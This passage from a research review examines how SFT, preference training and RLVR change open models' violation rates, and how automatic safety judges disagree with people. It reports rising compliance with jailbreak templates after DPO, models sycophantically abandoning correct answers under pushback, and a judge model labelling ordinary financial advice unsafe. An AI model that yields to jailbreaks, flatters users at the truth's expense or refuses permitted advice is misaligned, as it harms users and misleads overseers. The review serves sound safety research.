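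The five RL-Zero models had no SFT or DPO, and their violation rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the model trained on instruction following to 55.7% for the one trained on general requests. All five started from the same base model, so the kind of task in the reinforcement learning data seems to affect the violation rate a great deal. The general model had a higher violation rate than the base model on both benchmarks. Reinforcement learning can apparently make a model more willing or more able to carry out requests, including harmful ones, as it seems to have done with InstructGPT.

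Confused or irrelevant answers also count as safe, so the 10.3% does not show that training on instruction following taught the model to refuse. The RL-Zero models also received their prompts in a chat format, unlike the base model, which may account for part of any difference between them.

### Tülu 3 refused less after DPO

The developers of Tülu 3 published safety scores for the SFT, DPO and final versions of each model size, but not for the base models. Lambert and colleagues used six benchmarks and a classifier, WildGuard, that decides whether an answer is a refusal. A higher score is better on all six:

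| Benchmark | 8B: SFT | 8B: DPO | 8B: final | 70B: SFT | 70B: DPO | 70B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Do Anything Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
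| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| **Average** | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

On HarmBench, the 8-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 5 of 321 harmful requests after SFT and 18 after DPO. The increase was much larger on the Do Anything Now benchmark, which places HarmBench requests inside jailbreaks, templates circulating online that are meant to get around a model's refusals. The model failed to refuse 35 of that benchmark's 300 prompts after SFT, 91 after DPO and 114 after the final stage. This benchmark accounts for more than half of the fall in the average score during DPO. These scores measure only refusals, so they do not show how many of the additional answers were harmful.

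On XSTest, by contrast, the 8-billion-parameter model improved, handling 407 of the 450 prompts correctly after SFT and 416 after DPO. It may have refused fewer of the harmless requests, although the combined score cannot confirm this. That would fit the falling refusal rates elsewhere, since DPO may have made the model more likely to answer in general.

The way Lambert and colleagues built the preference data may explain the change. Some of the prompts came from the safety datasets, but GPT-4o rated the answers without a separate criterion for harmlessness, and DPO favored the answer with the highest average rating. Under the instruction-following rubric, an answer that did not match the intent of the request received the lowest rating, and the honesty rubric listed a refusal to answer as a sign of uncertainty. An answer that complied with a harmful request could therefore outscore a refusal.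 This explanation is plausible but not established, because GPT-4o may still have rated refusals highly. The choice of GPT-4o as the rater probably mattered little, since a smaller test with five different models as raters produced DPO models with safety averages between 61.6 and 62.8.

The way Lambert and colleagues chose their preference data also allowed safety to decline. They looked for the mixture with the best average across all their development benchmarks, and the safety suite was only one of these. During DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell by about six points, but it still improved by the developers' own measure because its overall average rose from 60.6 to 64.7. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 12.4 to 33.5.

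The SFT scores on two of the six benchmarks, WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest, may be somewhat inflated as a baseline because the SFT data included examples from the closely related collections WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Lambert and colleagues removed training prompts that shared long runs of words with the test prompts, but the remaining examples were still of a similar kind. They kept unseen benchmarks for other skills but had none for safety. The similarity between training and test prompts does not readily explain the larger falls on JailbreakTrigger and Do Anything Now.

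### Why the scores for OLMo 3 Think disagree

For OLMo 3 Think, the developers' scores contradict the outside audit. Ettinger and colleagues report one safety average for each stage, which rose during DPO. The violation rates that Latif and colleagues measured for the same stages also rose:

| Think, 7 billion parameters | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety average (higher is better) | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
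| SORRY-Bench, unsafe (lower is better) | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| AILuminate, unsafe (lower is better) | 13.8% | 18.2% | 15.3% |

Both sources report that the model became safer between DPO and the final stage, but they disagree on whether DPO, and therefore preference training, helped.

The choice of benchmarks could produce such a conflict even if every measurement were correct. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, the average of HarmBench and XSTest alone rose during DPO from about 95 to about 96, while the six-benchmark average that Lambert and colleagues used fell from 94.4 to 89.0. Both averages come from the same checkpoints, answers and scorer. A safety average that includes harmless requests can also rise because a model refuses fewer of them, which would not improve its SORRY-Bench or AILuminate violation rate.

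The models may also have behaved differently because the test settings differed. Ettinger and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, allowed up to 32,768 tokens and averaged three runs. Latif and colleagues generated one answer without randomness and limited reasoning models to 12,000 tokens. Without randomness, a reasoning model can repeat itself until it reaches the limit, as VibeThinker-3B did, but every OLMo 3 model produced an answer to every prompt, so repetition does not explain the result here. The settings may still have had less obvious effects.

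Chance could explain the developers' figure more easily than the auditors'. The developers' average rose by only 1.9 points, and for the 32-billion-parameter Think model it rose by only 0.5 points, from 64.8 to 65.3. Violations on AILuminate rose by about 52 answers out of 1,200. The audit and the developers measured different things, so both results could be correct. DPO probably made the audited model more likely to give unsafe answers to the requests in the audit, and had little effect, or a slightly favorable one, on the developers' broader measure.

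### An unstable starting point

The base model's 39.0% is the least dependable figure in the audit. Its confidence interval is only about nine points wide, but the interval accounts only for the choice of prompts, not the choice of format. A base model lacks the consistent way of beginning an answer that SFT teaches, and small changes to the beginning can have large effects.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid et al., 2026) found that changing only how a base model's reply begins can change whether it refuses or complies. The paper's mathematics experiments, which used the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model as the audit, give an idea of how strong such an effect can be. Supplying the first two tokens of each answer raised the model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement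 learning. Those tokens contained no instruction and no hint about the solution.

Wang and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain in ability from reinforcement learning came from starting the answer differently. The trained model and the base model differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens. Given the same text up to that point, their predictions for what followed were mostly the same. In one training run, the probability of the helpful opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65.

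Something similar may be true of refusals. If a base model already continues some openings with a refusal, violations may have fallen during SFT partly because the model learned to start its answers with those openings. The model would still be safer to use, but the 36-point fall would be a poor measure of how much SFT had taught it about harmful requests. A different opening might also have produced a much lower or higher starting rate.

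The choice of judge adds to the uncertainty. In a separate comparison, the base model's violation rate was 50%, 33% or 28% depending on the judge, and only one of the three judges rated the general RL-Zero model as less safe than the base model. A reported reduction from the base model can therefore vary by tens of percentage points without any change in the trained model. The comparison between SFT and DPO is less affected because both checkpoints use a chat format and have learned how to begin an answer.

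### What else changes between stages

Even the comparison between SFT and DPO does not isolate the effect of the training method, because each stage of OLMo 3 has its own dataset. For the Instruct line, Ettinger and colleagues designed the preference data to include multi-turn conversations and encourage shorter answers. The rise in violations during DPO could come from the method, from those design choices, or from a shortage of preference pairs that favor refusals. With more such pairs, violations might have fallen.

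Score changes between the DPO checkpoint and the final model reflect a later training stage, not preference training. For Tülu 3, this stage was RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program could check. It had no safety objective, yet the 8-billion-parameter model's safety average fell by another 1.7 points, while the 405-billion-parameter model's rose by 1.2. OLMo 3 extends this stage to code and general conversation, including tasks without a checkable answer. When Ettinger and colleagues continued it from 750 to 2,300 steps for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The difference in safety score between a final model and its SFT checkpoint therefore includes the effect of this later stage, and could be much larger or smaller than the effect of preference training alone.

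Each published checkpoint is also one selected result from a training process that involves chance. Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data. The average across all benchmarks ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, and they kept the best version. Safety scores may vary by more or less than this average, but the confidence intervals above apply only to particular checkpoints and do not include variation between training runs.

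Changing one part of the training while keeping the rest the same gives firmer evidence about causes. Lambert and colleagues did this with the SFT data of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Removing the safety datasets lowered the model's safety average after SFT from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed roughly the same. Removing a large set of real users' conversations with chatbots raised the safety average from 93.1 to 95.2. All three versions went through SFT, so the differences come mainly from the examples and not from the method.

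## Experiments that change the training signal

To separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, researchers can train several models from the same starting point and vary the training signal (the examples, preferences or rewards that a model learns from). Most of these experiments suggest that what the preference data contains affects safety more than whether preferences are used at all. The evidence is uneven because few of the experiments isolate that comparison and several measure harms other than violations.

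### One model and fourteen sets of preferences

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran the most direct test. They took the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter predecessor of Tülu 3, and applied DPO to it 14 times, each with different preference data. Their safety score combines ToxiGen, the test for toxic text, with XSTest, the test for refusals. The SFT checkpoint scored 91.8 (higher is better), and the 14 DPO models scored between 58.1 and 93.1.

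The same method could therefore leave the same model slightly safer or much less safe, depending on the preference data. Most preference data had little effect on this score. Twelve of the 14 models scored between 89.5 and 93.1, including models trained on votes from question-and-answer websites and on ratings of mathematical reasoning. The other two, which were trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare the answers of two chatbots, scored 67.3 and 58.1.

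Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers prefer more toxic answers. Another possible explanation is that the volunteers preferred almost any answer to a refusal. The combined score can't show which explanation is right, because a model that stopped refusing XSTest's unsafe prompts would lose many points even if it wrote nothing toxic.

The researchers also compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers most often use for RLHF. Both methods used the same preference pairs, and the larger datasets were cut to the same size:

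| Preference data | Safety after DPO | Safety after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on web posts) | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar (ratings by a model) | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback (ratings by a model) | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO's average advantage of 2.3 points comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena. The two methods were within 0.7 points of each other on the other four datasets. The choice of method mattered mainly when the data lowered safety, and even then both methods left the model much less safe than the SFT checkpoint.

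### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built safety into the training signal from the start. They began with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B that had been through SFT on 52,000 general instruction-following examples. A single preference between two answers forces a rater to weigh helpfulness against harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the request better, but a refusal is safer. Safe RLHF collects the two judgments separately and combines them only during training:

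1. Crowdworkers label each answer as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model learns the helpfulness rankings and gives each answer y to a prompt x a score R(y, x).
3. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Its score C(y, x) is higher for more harmful answers. Training treats 1/(1 + e^(−C)) as the probability that an answer is harmful, so a cost of 0 means 50% and a cost of −3 means about 5%.
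4. Reinforcement learning looks for the model with the highest average reward among those whose average cost stays within a limit c:

 maximize E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] ≤ c

5. A number called a Lagrange multiplier, λ, sets how heavily training penalizes cost. The problem becomes

 min over the model, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R] + λ · (E[C] − c)

 and training alternates between updating the model and updating λ.

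The rule for the multiplier is

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (E[C] − c)

where α sets the size of each adjustment. In the second and third rounds of training, Dai and colleagues used α = 0.04 and c = −3. Suppose λ is 1 and the model's average cost is −1, which is above the limit. The multiplier then rises to about 1.08, so the next update puts more weight on avoiding harm. If the average cost is −5, the multiplier falls to about 0.92, and training shifts toward helpfulness.

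Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a limit on the cost of every answer, then replace it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. The weaker limit still permits violations. If 90% of answers had a cost of −5 and 10% had a cost of +5, the average would be −4, which satisfies a limit of −3. The limit also relies on the cost model, which classified 85% to 96% of test answers correctly, depending on the round.

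#### Results after three rounds

The researchers ran the procedure three times. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training data. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the third-round model. In human ratings, the third-round model also led Alpaca-7B by 238 Elo points for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness, equivalent to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons. The gain in helpfulness suggests that the model did not become safer merely by refusing everything.

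The "before" model had already been through SFT, so this fall is more clearly due to preference training than Llama 2's is. But Alpaca-7B had far more room for improvement than OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint, which gave unsafe answers to only 3% of SORRY-Bench prompts. The result shows how much preference training can help a model with little safety training, but not how much it adds to a modern SFT recipe.

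The test prompts also resembled the training prompts. Some were a 10% sample from each round of the red teaming that supplied training prompts. The rest came from public datasets, with training prompts excluded, or were written for the 14 harm categories that crowdworkers had used to label the training data. The 2.45% rate is therefore good evidence about familiar kinds of harmful request, but weaker evidence about new ones.

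#### Changing only the labels or the weights

Two further experiments help explain the improvement. In one, Dai and colleagues reused the first-round answers but asked crowdworkers for a single overall preference, then trained a model with ordinary RLHF. In GPT-4's comparisons, helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Both methods used the same answers, so the difference came from what the raters judged and how training used their judgments. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately may also have produced cleaner data. Crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, but on only 61.7% of overall preferences.

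The other experiment kept the separate models but replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight ν, making the training reward R − ν · C. The researchers tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The highest and lowest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF, so the results depended on how the two signals were combined as well as on the labels.

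### General-purpose preferences

Most preference datasets do not treat each kind of harm separately. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) examined how training on one such dataset affected five aspects of trustworthiness. The dataset contained about 100,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collection. The four base models were Llama-7B and three models from Pythia, an open family built for research, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers (SFT), then trained one copy of the result with PPO and another with DPO.

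| Aspect | Measure | Change from base model | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Highest Perspective API score among five continuations | Negligible | Slight rise in SFT, slight fall in preference training |
| Stereotypical bias | Share of 1,152 biased statements the model agrees with | Up 150% | SFT |
| Machine ethics | Share of 983 wrongful acts the model fails to call wrong | Down 31% (better) | Both |
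| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Down 25% (worse) | SFT |
| Privacy | How often the model reveals details it was told to keep private | Up 12% (worse) | Preference training |

The percentages are relative to the starting score, which makes some changes look larger than they would in percentage points. On machine ethics, the average error rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and to 40.3% after DPO. Those drops of 18.5 and 16.5 percentage points are 33% and 29% of the original rate, an average of 31%. The bias score rose by 150%, to two and a half times its starting value, going from below 0.4 to above 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1.

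Li and colleagues count SFT as part of RLHF, so their main figures measure the combined effect of SFT and preference training. Only the decline in privacy came mainly from preference training. In the privacy test, a user gives the model personal details such as a phone number, says they are private, and then asks for them. A model that has learned to follow the latest request is more likely to reveal them.

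The bias and ethics results may also share a cause. Both tests ask the model to choose between "Yes" and "No". In the bias test, "Yes" means agreeing with a biased statement. In the ethics test, "Yes" is always the correct answer because every act described is wrong. A model that simply said "Yes" more often would therefore score as both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data taught the models to agree with users, which would explain the rise in bias. The same habit could explain some of the apparent gain in ethics, but the test can't show whether it does because it includes no harmless acts.

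Toxicity barely changed overall because the same dataset had opposite effects at different stages of training. Perspective API gave 5.7% of the preferred answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones a toxicity score above 0.5. SFT trains the model to copy the preferred answers, including the toxic ones, and it slightly increased toxicity. PPO and DPO train the model to favor the preferred answers over the rejected ones, and this roughly canceled the increase.

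A dataset's effect also depends on the starting model and the test. Ivison and colleagues applied DPO to Tülu 2 with the same Anthropic collection and found that its truthfulness score rose from 56.6 to 65.6. Both studies used TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, but Ivison and colleagues scored answers the model wrote itself for being both true and informative, whereas Li and colleagues used multiple choice. Most of the decline that Li and colleagues measured happened during SFT, which Tülu 2 had already completed with other data.

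### Agreement learned from neutral data

The answers themselves do not always show the effect of preference data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. They asked each model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or a demand to admit a mistake. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones, averaged over 11 challenges.

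The rate for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct model was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% for the final version. To find the cause of the increase, Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with different parts of its data. In about half of the roughly 260,000 pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model in the same family. In most of the others, GPT-4.1 had picked the better answer from those given by a varied pool of models.

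| Preference data for DPO | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| Full OLMo 3 data | 31.6% |
| Pairs judged by GPT-4.1 only | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-32B preferred, Qwen3-0.6B rejected | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B preferred, Qwen3-32B rejected | 0.6% |

The last two rows use the same method and answers and differ only in the direction of the preference. Reversing the preference nearly eliminated sycophancy, but it also lowered accuracy on the full set of questions from 56.3% to 39.3%, largely because many answers no longer contained a readable choice.

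Nothing in the preference data obviously favored sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and a keyword search followed by an automated rater found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact. A judge found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy did not reduce it.

Blank and colleagues explain the effect through DPO's objective. If model C writes every preferred answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best accounts for the preferences is

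r(y) = ln( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that each model would write answer y. The trained model therefore moves toward whatever distinguishes C from R, even if no rater intended to reward it. This can exaggerate a trait. Qwen3-32B had a sycophancy rate of only 13.6%, but that was more than 20 times the 0.6% rate of Qwen3-0.6B, and the model trained on their pairs reached 38.1%.

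Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. A gap in ability could account for some of this, since the larger Qwen3 models were usually more sycophantic. A pair of OLMo 2 models helps separate the effects of sycophancy and ability because the smaller model was more sycophantic. Training that favored the smaller model's answers gave a sycophancy rate of 17.9%, compared with 11.9% for training that favored the larger model's. This supports the explanation based on sycophancy, although the effect was modest.

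The second check uses Tülu 3, whose original DPO stage lowered sycophancy from 11.4% to 7.0%. That stage used GPT-4o's ratings of answers from many models. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of the two Qwen3 models, sycophancy rose to 27.0%.

The size of the effect depends on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the OLMo 3 model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. The study did not measure safety violations, so it does not show whether the same pairs caused the rise in unsafe answers during OLMo 3's DPO stage.

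### A model that could barely write Hausa

A training experiment can reveal nothing about violations if the starting model cannot produce a usable harmful answer. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) encountered this problem in Hausa, a major West African language. The paper calls Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct its base model, although that model had already been trained to follow instructions. The training data were 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset, machine-translated into Hausa, and people had corrected 3,000 of them. The researchers trained the model with SFT on either the corrected examples or all 10,000, then applied DPO to each resulting model.

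Google's Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. It also rated the quality of the language, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 1:

| Model | Harmful prompts "refused" | False refusal rate | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100% | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.35 |
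| DPO after SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| DPO after SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.04 |

The first column counts every answer that the judge labeled safe, so it is not a refusal rate in the usual sense. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the starting model produced garbled text about the shop and never declined. The answer violated no rule because the model could barely write Hausa. Since the model's violation rate was already zero, training could not lower it, and the experiment cannot show whether SFT or DPO made the model safer.

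The other columns are more informative. SFT taught the model to write better refusals but also to refuse many harmless requests. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO then made refusals more precise but reduced fluency. However, the DPO models scored almost the same as the starting model on every measure, and some of their sample answers were nearly identical to its own, so DPO may have just undone SFT. Gemini was the only judge, so its errors in Hausa could also have affected the results.

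### Training without preferences

If the content of the training signal matters most, training without preferences should also be able to change a model's safety. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained with RLVR on mathematics or code and two trained with SFT on mathematics, comparing each with its starting model. They used 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections, and HarmBench's classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. On average, the violation rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.75 points after SFT.

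The average for RLVR hides changes in both directions. Combining the published rates for the five collections gives these totals:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO algorithm) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++ algorithm) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
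| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, mathematics (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, mathematics (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The rate rose for four of the six RLVR models. The average fell only because of the two that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to about 60% of the prompts before training. The 32-billion-parameter model's four-point rise is unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts (p ≈ 0.001 in a standard two-proportion test), but it is much smaller than the rises of 15 and 34 points after SFT from the same starting model.

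The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method either. Cho and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter RLVR model themselves, while other groups trained and released the two SFT models. All three were trained on mathematics, but on different examples. The two SFT models differed by 19 points, which suggests that their data or training settings mattered a great deal. Violation rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10% to 56% across the OLMo 3 RL-Zero models, which also shows that RLVR's effect on safety varies.

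Cho and colleagues offer a theory of when RLVR should preserve safety. Let s be the probability that an answer is safe, g its reward and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches the best possible solution, the change in the average safety of answers to a prompt is

Cov(s, e^(g/β)) / E[e^(g/β)]

with both quantities calculated over the starting model's answers. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when safer answers also tend to earn higher rewards and negative when they tend to earn lower ones. It is zero when reward and safety are unrelated, as Cho and colleagues expect for a reward that only checks mathematics.

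The formula also applies to RLHF if a reward learned from human preferences replaces the program-supplied reward g. Safety then improves if the preferred answers tend to be the safer ones, and declines if they tend to be the more harmful ones. This fits the finding that Anthropic's models became easier to provoke when trained only for helpfulness. But the formula covers only prompts for which the reward is defined, so it does not predict how training on mathematics will affect answers to harmful requests, or how ordinary preference pairs will affect a model's response to a user who objects. Those effects depend on how the model generalizes, which researchers currently have to measure.

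No experiment has used the same answers to harmful requests for both SFT and preference training and then compared violation rates. Blank and colleagues came closest, but they measured sycophancy. SFT on the preferred answers from OLMo 3's DPO data raised the sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 31.6%. The preferred answers alone accounted for a little under half of the increase, and learning from the contrast with rejected answers seems to have added the rest. The strongest evidence that data matter more than method for safety scores is still the large decline in those scores that Ivison and colleagues measured after training on Chatbot Arena's preferences, though they measured it on a single 13-billion-parameter model.

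## How automatic scores differ from human scores

Most violation rates for open models come from automatic judges, because having people label thousands of answers for every checkpoint would be slow and expensive. Validation studies often find that these judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. But a judge's mistakes can be mostly in one direction, and even a modest number of them can distort the low violation rates that models tend to have after safety training.

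### Three kinds of judge

The simplest automatic judge searches each answer for phrases common in refusals, such as "I'm sorry". This is fast and always gives the same result, but such phrases don't reliably show what an answer contains. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a list of them to measure how often audio-language models, which accept spoken requests, refused. The list includes "avoid", "Hello!" and "It's important to note", so instructions for mixing chemicals would count as a refusal if they warned the reader to avoid open flames. The method would also miss any refusal that used none of the listed phrases and count it as an answer.

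Lin and colleagues used a different judge to detect harm. Of the answers that the model Qwen2-Audio gave to 250 harmful spoken requests, the phrase list classified 62.0% as refusals and the other judge classified 51.6% as violations. These figures add up to 113.6%, so at least 34 answers were counted as both. Some of these may have been apologies followed by harmful content, like those of the early Llama 2 models, but for the rest, one of the two methods was wrong.

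A trained classifier is a language model fine-tuned on labeled examples. One example is WildGuard, which Lambert and colleagues used to detect refusals by Tülu 3. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compared two others. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels answers as safe or unsafe using MLCommons' list of hazards. SORRY-Bench's judge classifies whether an answer fulfills the request. It is a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,640 prompts and answers with human labels.

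These classifiers can show opposite trends in a model's safety. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on general instructions, the harmfulness rate measured by Llama Guard 3 fell between the first and last pass through the data, while the compliance rate measured by SORRY-Bench's judge rose overall. Both results could be correct, since a model can respond to an unsafe request without giving a harmful answer. Classifiers also make mistakes, typically on text unlike their training examples or on safe answers that discuss a dangerous topic.

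The third kind of judge is a general-purpose language model with the safety rule written into its prompt. Researchers can change the rule without training a new classifier, but different models may interpret the same rule differently. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six models that labeled the same answers under the same instructions. Their labels were fairly close on violence, crime and similar harms. On financial and other regulated advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by labeling most answers unsafe. Its stated reason was that a language model should not give such advice.

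### The same systems under different judges

Latif and colleagues scored seven other systems with the judges they had used for OLMo 3: Claude Haiku 4.5, SORRY-Bench's own judge and Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's classifier. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge labeled as violations:

| System | SORRY-Bench, Haiku | SORRY-Bench, own judge | AILuminate, Haiku | AILuminate, Llama Guard 2 |
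|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 | 23.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.8 | 18.2 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.7 | 13.1 | 10.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.3 | 28.2 | 15.5 | 4.9 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 14.5 | 38.5 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 53.6 | 83.0 | 54.5 | 26.9 |

Every system had a higher violation rate when scored by SORRY-Bench's judge than when scored by Haiku, and a lower rate when scored by Llama Guard 2. The order of the systems also changed. On SORRY-Bench, GPT-5.5 had a lower rate than the far smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B when Haiku scored the answers, but a higher rate when the benchmark's own judge did. Either gap could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1 for each in a two-proportion test). The change is clearer for Claude Opus 4.8, whose rate was level with Qwen2.5-1.5B's under Haiku but 10 points above it under SORRY-Bench's judge.

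Empty and blocked answers explain little of the difference. On 91 of the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts, GPT-5.5 returned an empty answer or its provider blocked the request, and Latif and colleagues counted these cases as safe. Excluding them raises GPT-5.5's violation rate, as judged by Haiku, only from 3.4% to 4.3%. Latif and colleagues also warn that the rates from SORRY-Bench's judge may not all come from matching generation settings, so some of the difference could arise because the judges scored different answers.

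A separate comparison avoids that problem because three prompted judges labeled the same answers. Haiku labeled about 23% of them unsafe, compared with 16% for a GPT model and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. Latif and colleagues examined 246 disagreements. In 134 of them, only Haiku had labeled the answer unsafe, often because of a borderline explanation, a long discussion of a harmful topic or a short, ambiguous reply. Each judge was highly consistent when it labeled the same answer again, so the gaps mostly reflect stable differences in strictness, which averaging repeated labels from one judge would not remove.

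The judges agreed much better on which checkpoints were safer, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. They are therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often a model breaks a rule, although they can still reverse the order of two models with similar rates. Opus 5.5 also declined to score some answers about chemical and biological weapons. Latif and colleagues excluded these answers, so the violation rate based on Opus 5.5's scores may leave out some of the most dangerous content.

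### How closely judges agree with people

Researchers check automatic judges against human labels because comparing judges with each other does not show which one is right. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge has no meaningful accuracy until someone has defined precisely what counts as a violation.

The share of matching labels can also be misleading. If 95% of answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe will agree with people 95% of the time without detecting a single violation. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

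κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels, and p_e is the share expected by chance if the judge and the people each kept their overall proportions of safe and unsafe labels but assigned them independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge that calls everything safe would score 0.

Lin and colleagues published enough detail to calculate kappa by hand. Annotators labeled 500 answers from five audio-language models without knowing which model had produced them or what the judge had decided. The judge was SORRY-Bench's classifier:

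| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| Total | 274 | 226 | 500 |

The labels match for 454 answers, so p_o is 0.908. People called 62.8% of the answers safe and the judge called 54.8% safe, which gives

p_e = 0.628 × 0.548 + 0.372 × 0.452 = 0.512

and a kappa of 0.81.

This is high agreement, but the judge flagged 43 answers that people considered safe and missed only three that they considered unsafe. The sample's violation rate is therefore 45.2% according to the judge and 37.2% according to people. All 43 wrongly flagged answers began with a clear refusal and continued with related but harmless content, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. Such errors might partly explain the high rates that this judge gave GPT-5.5 and the Claude models, if those models often explain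 their refusals.

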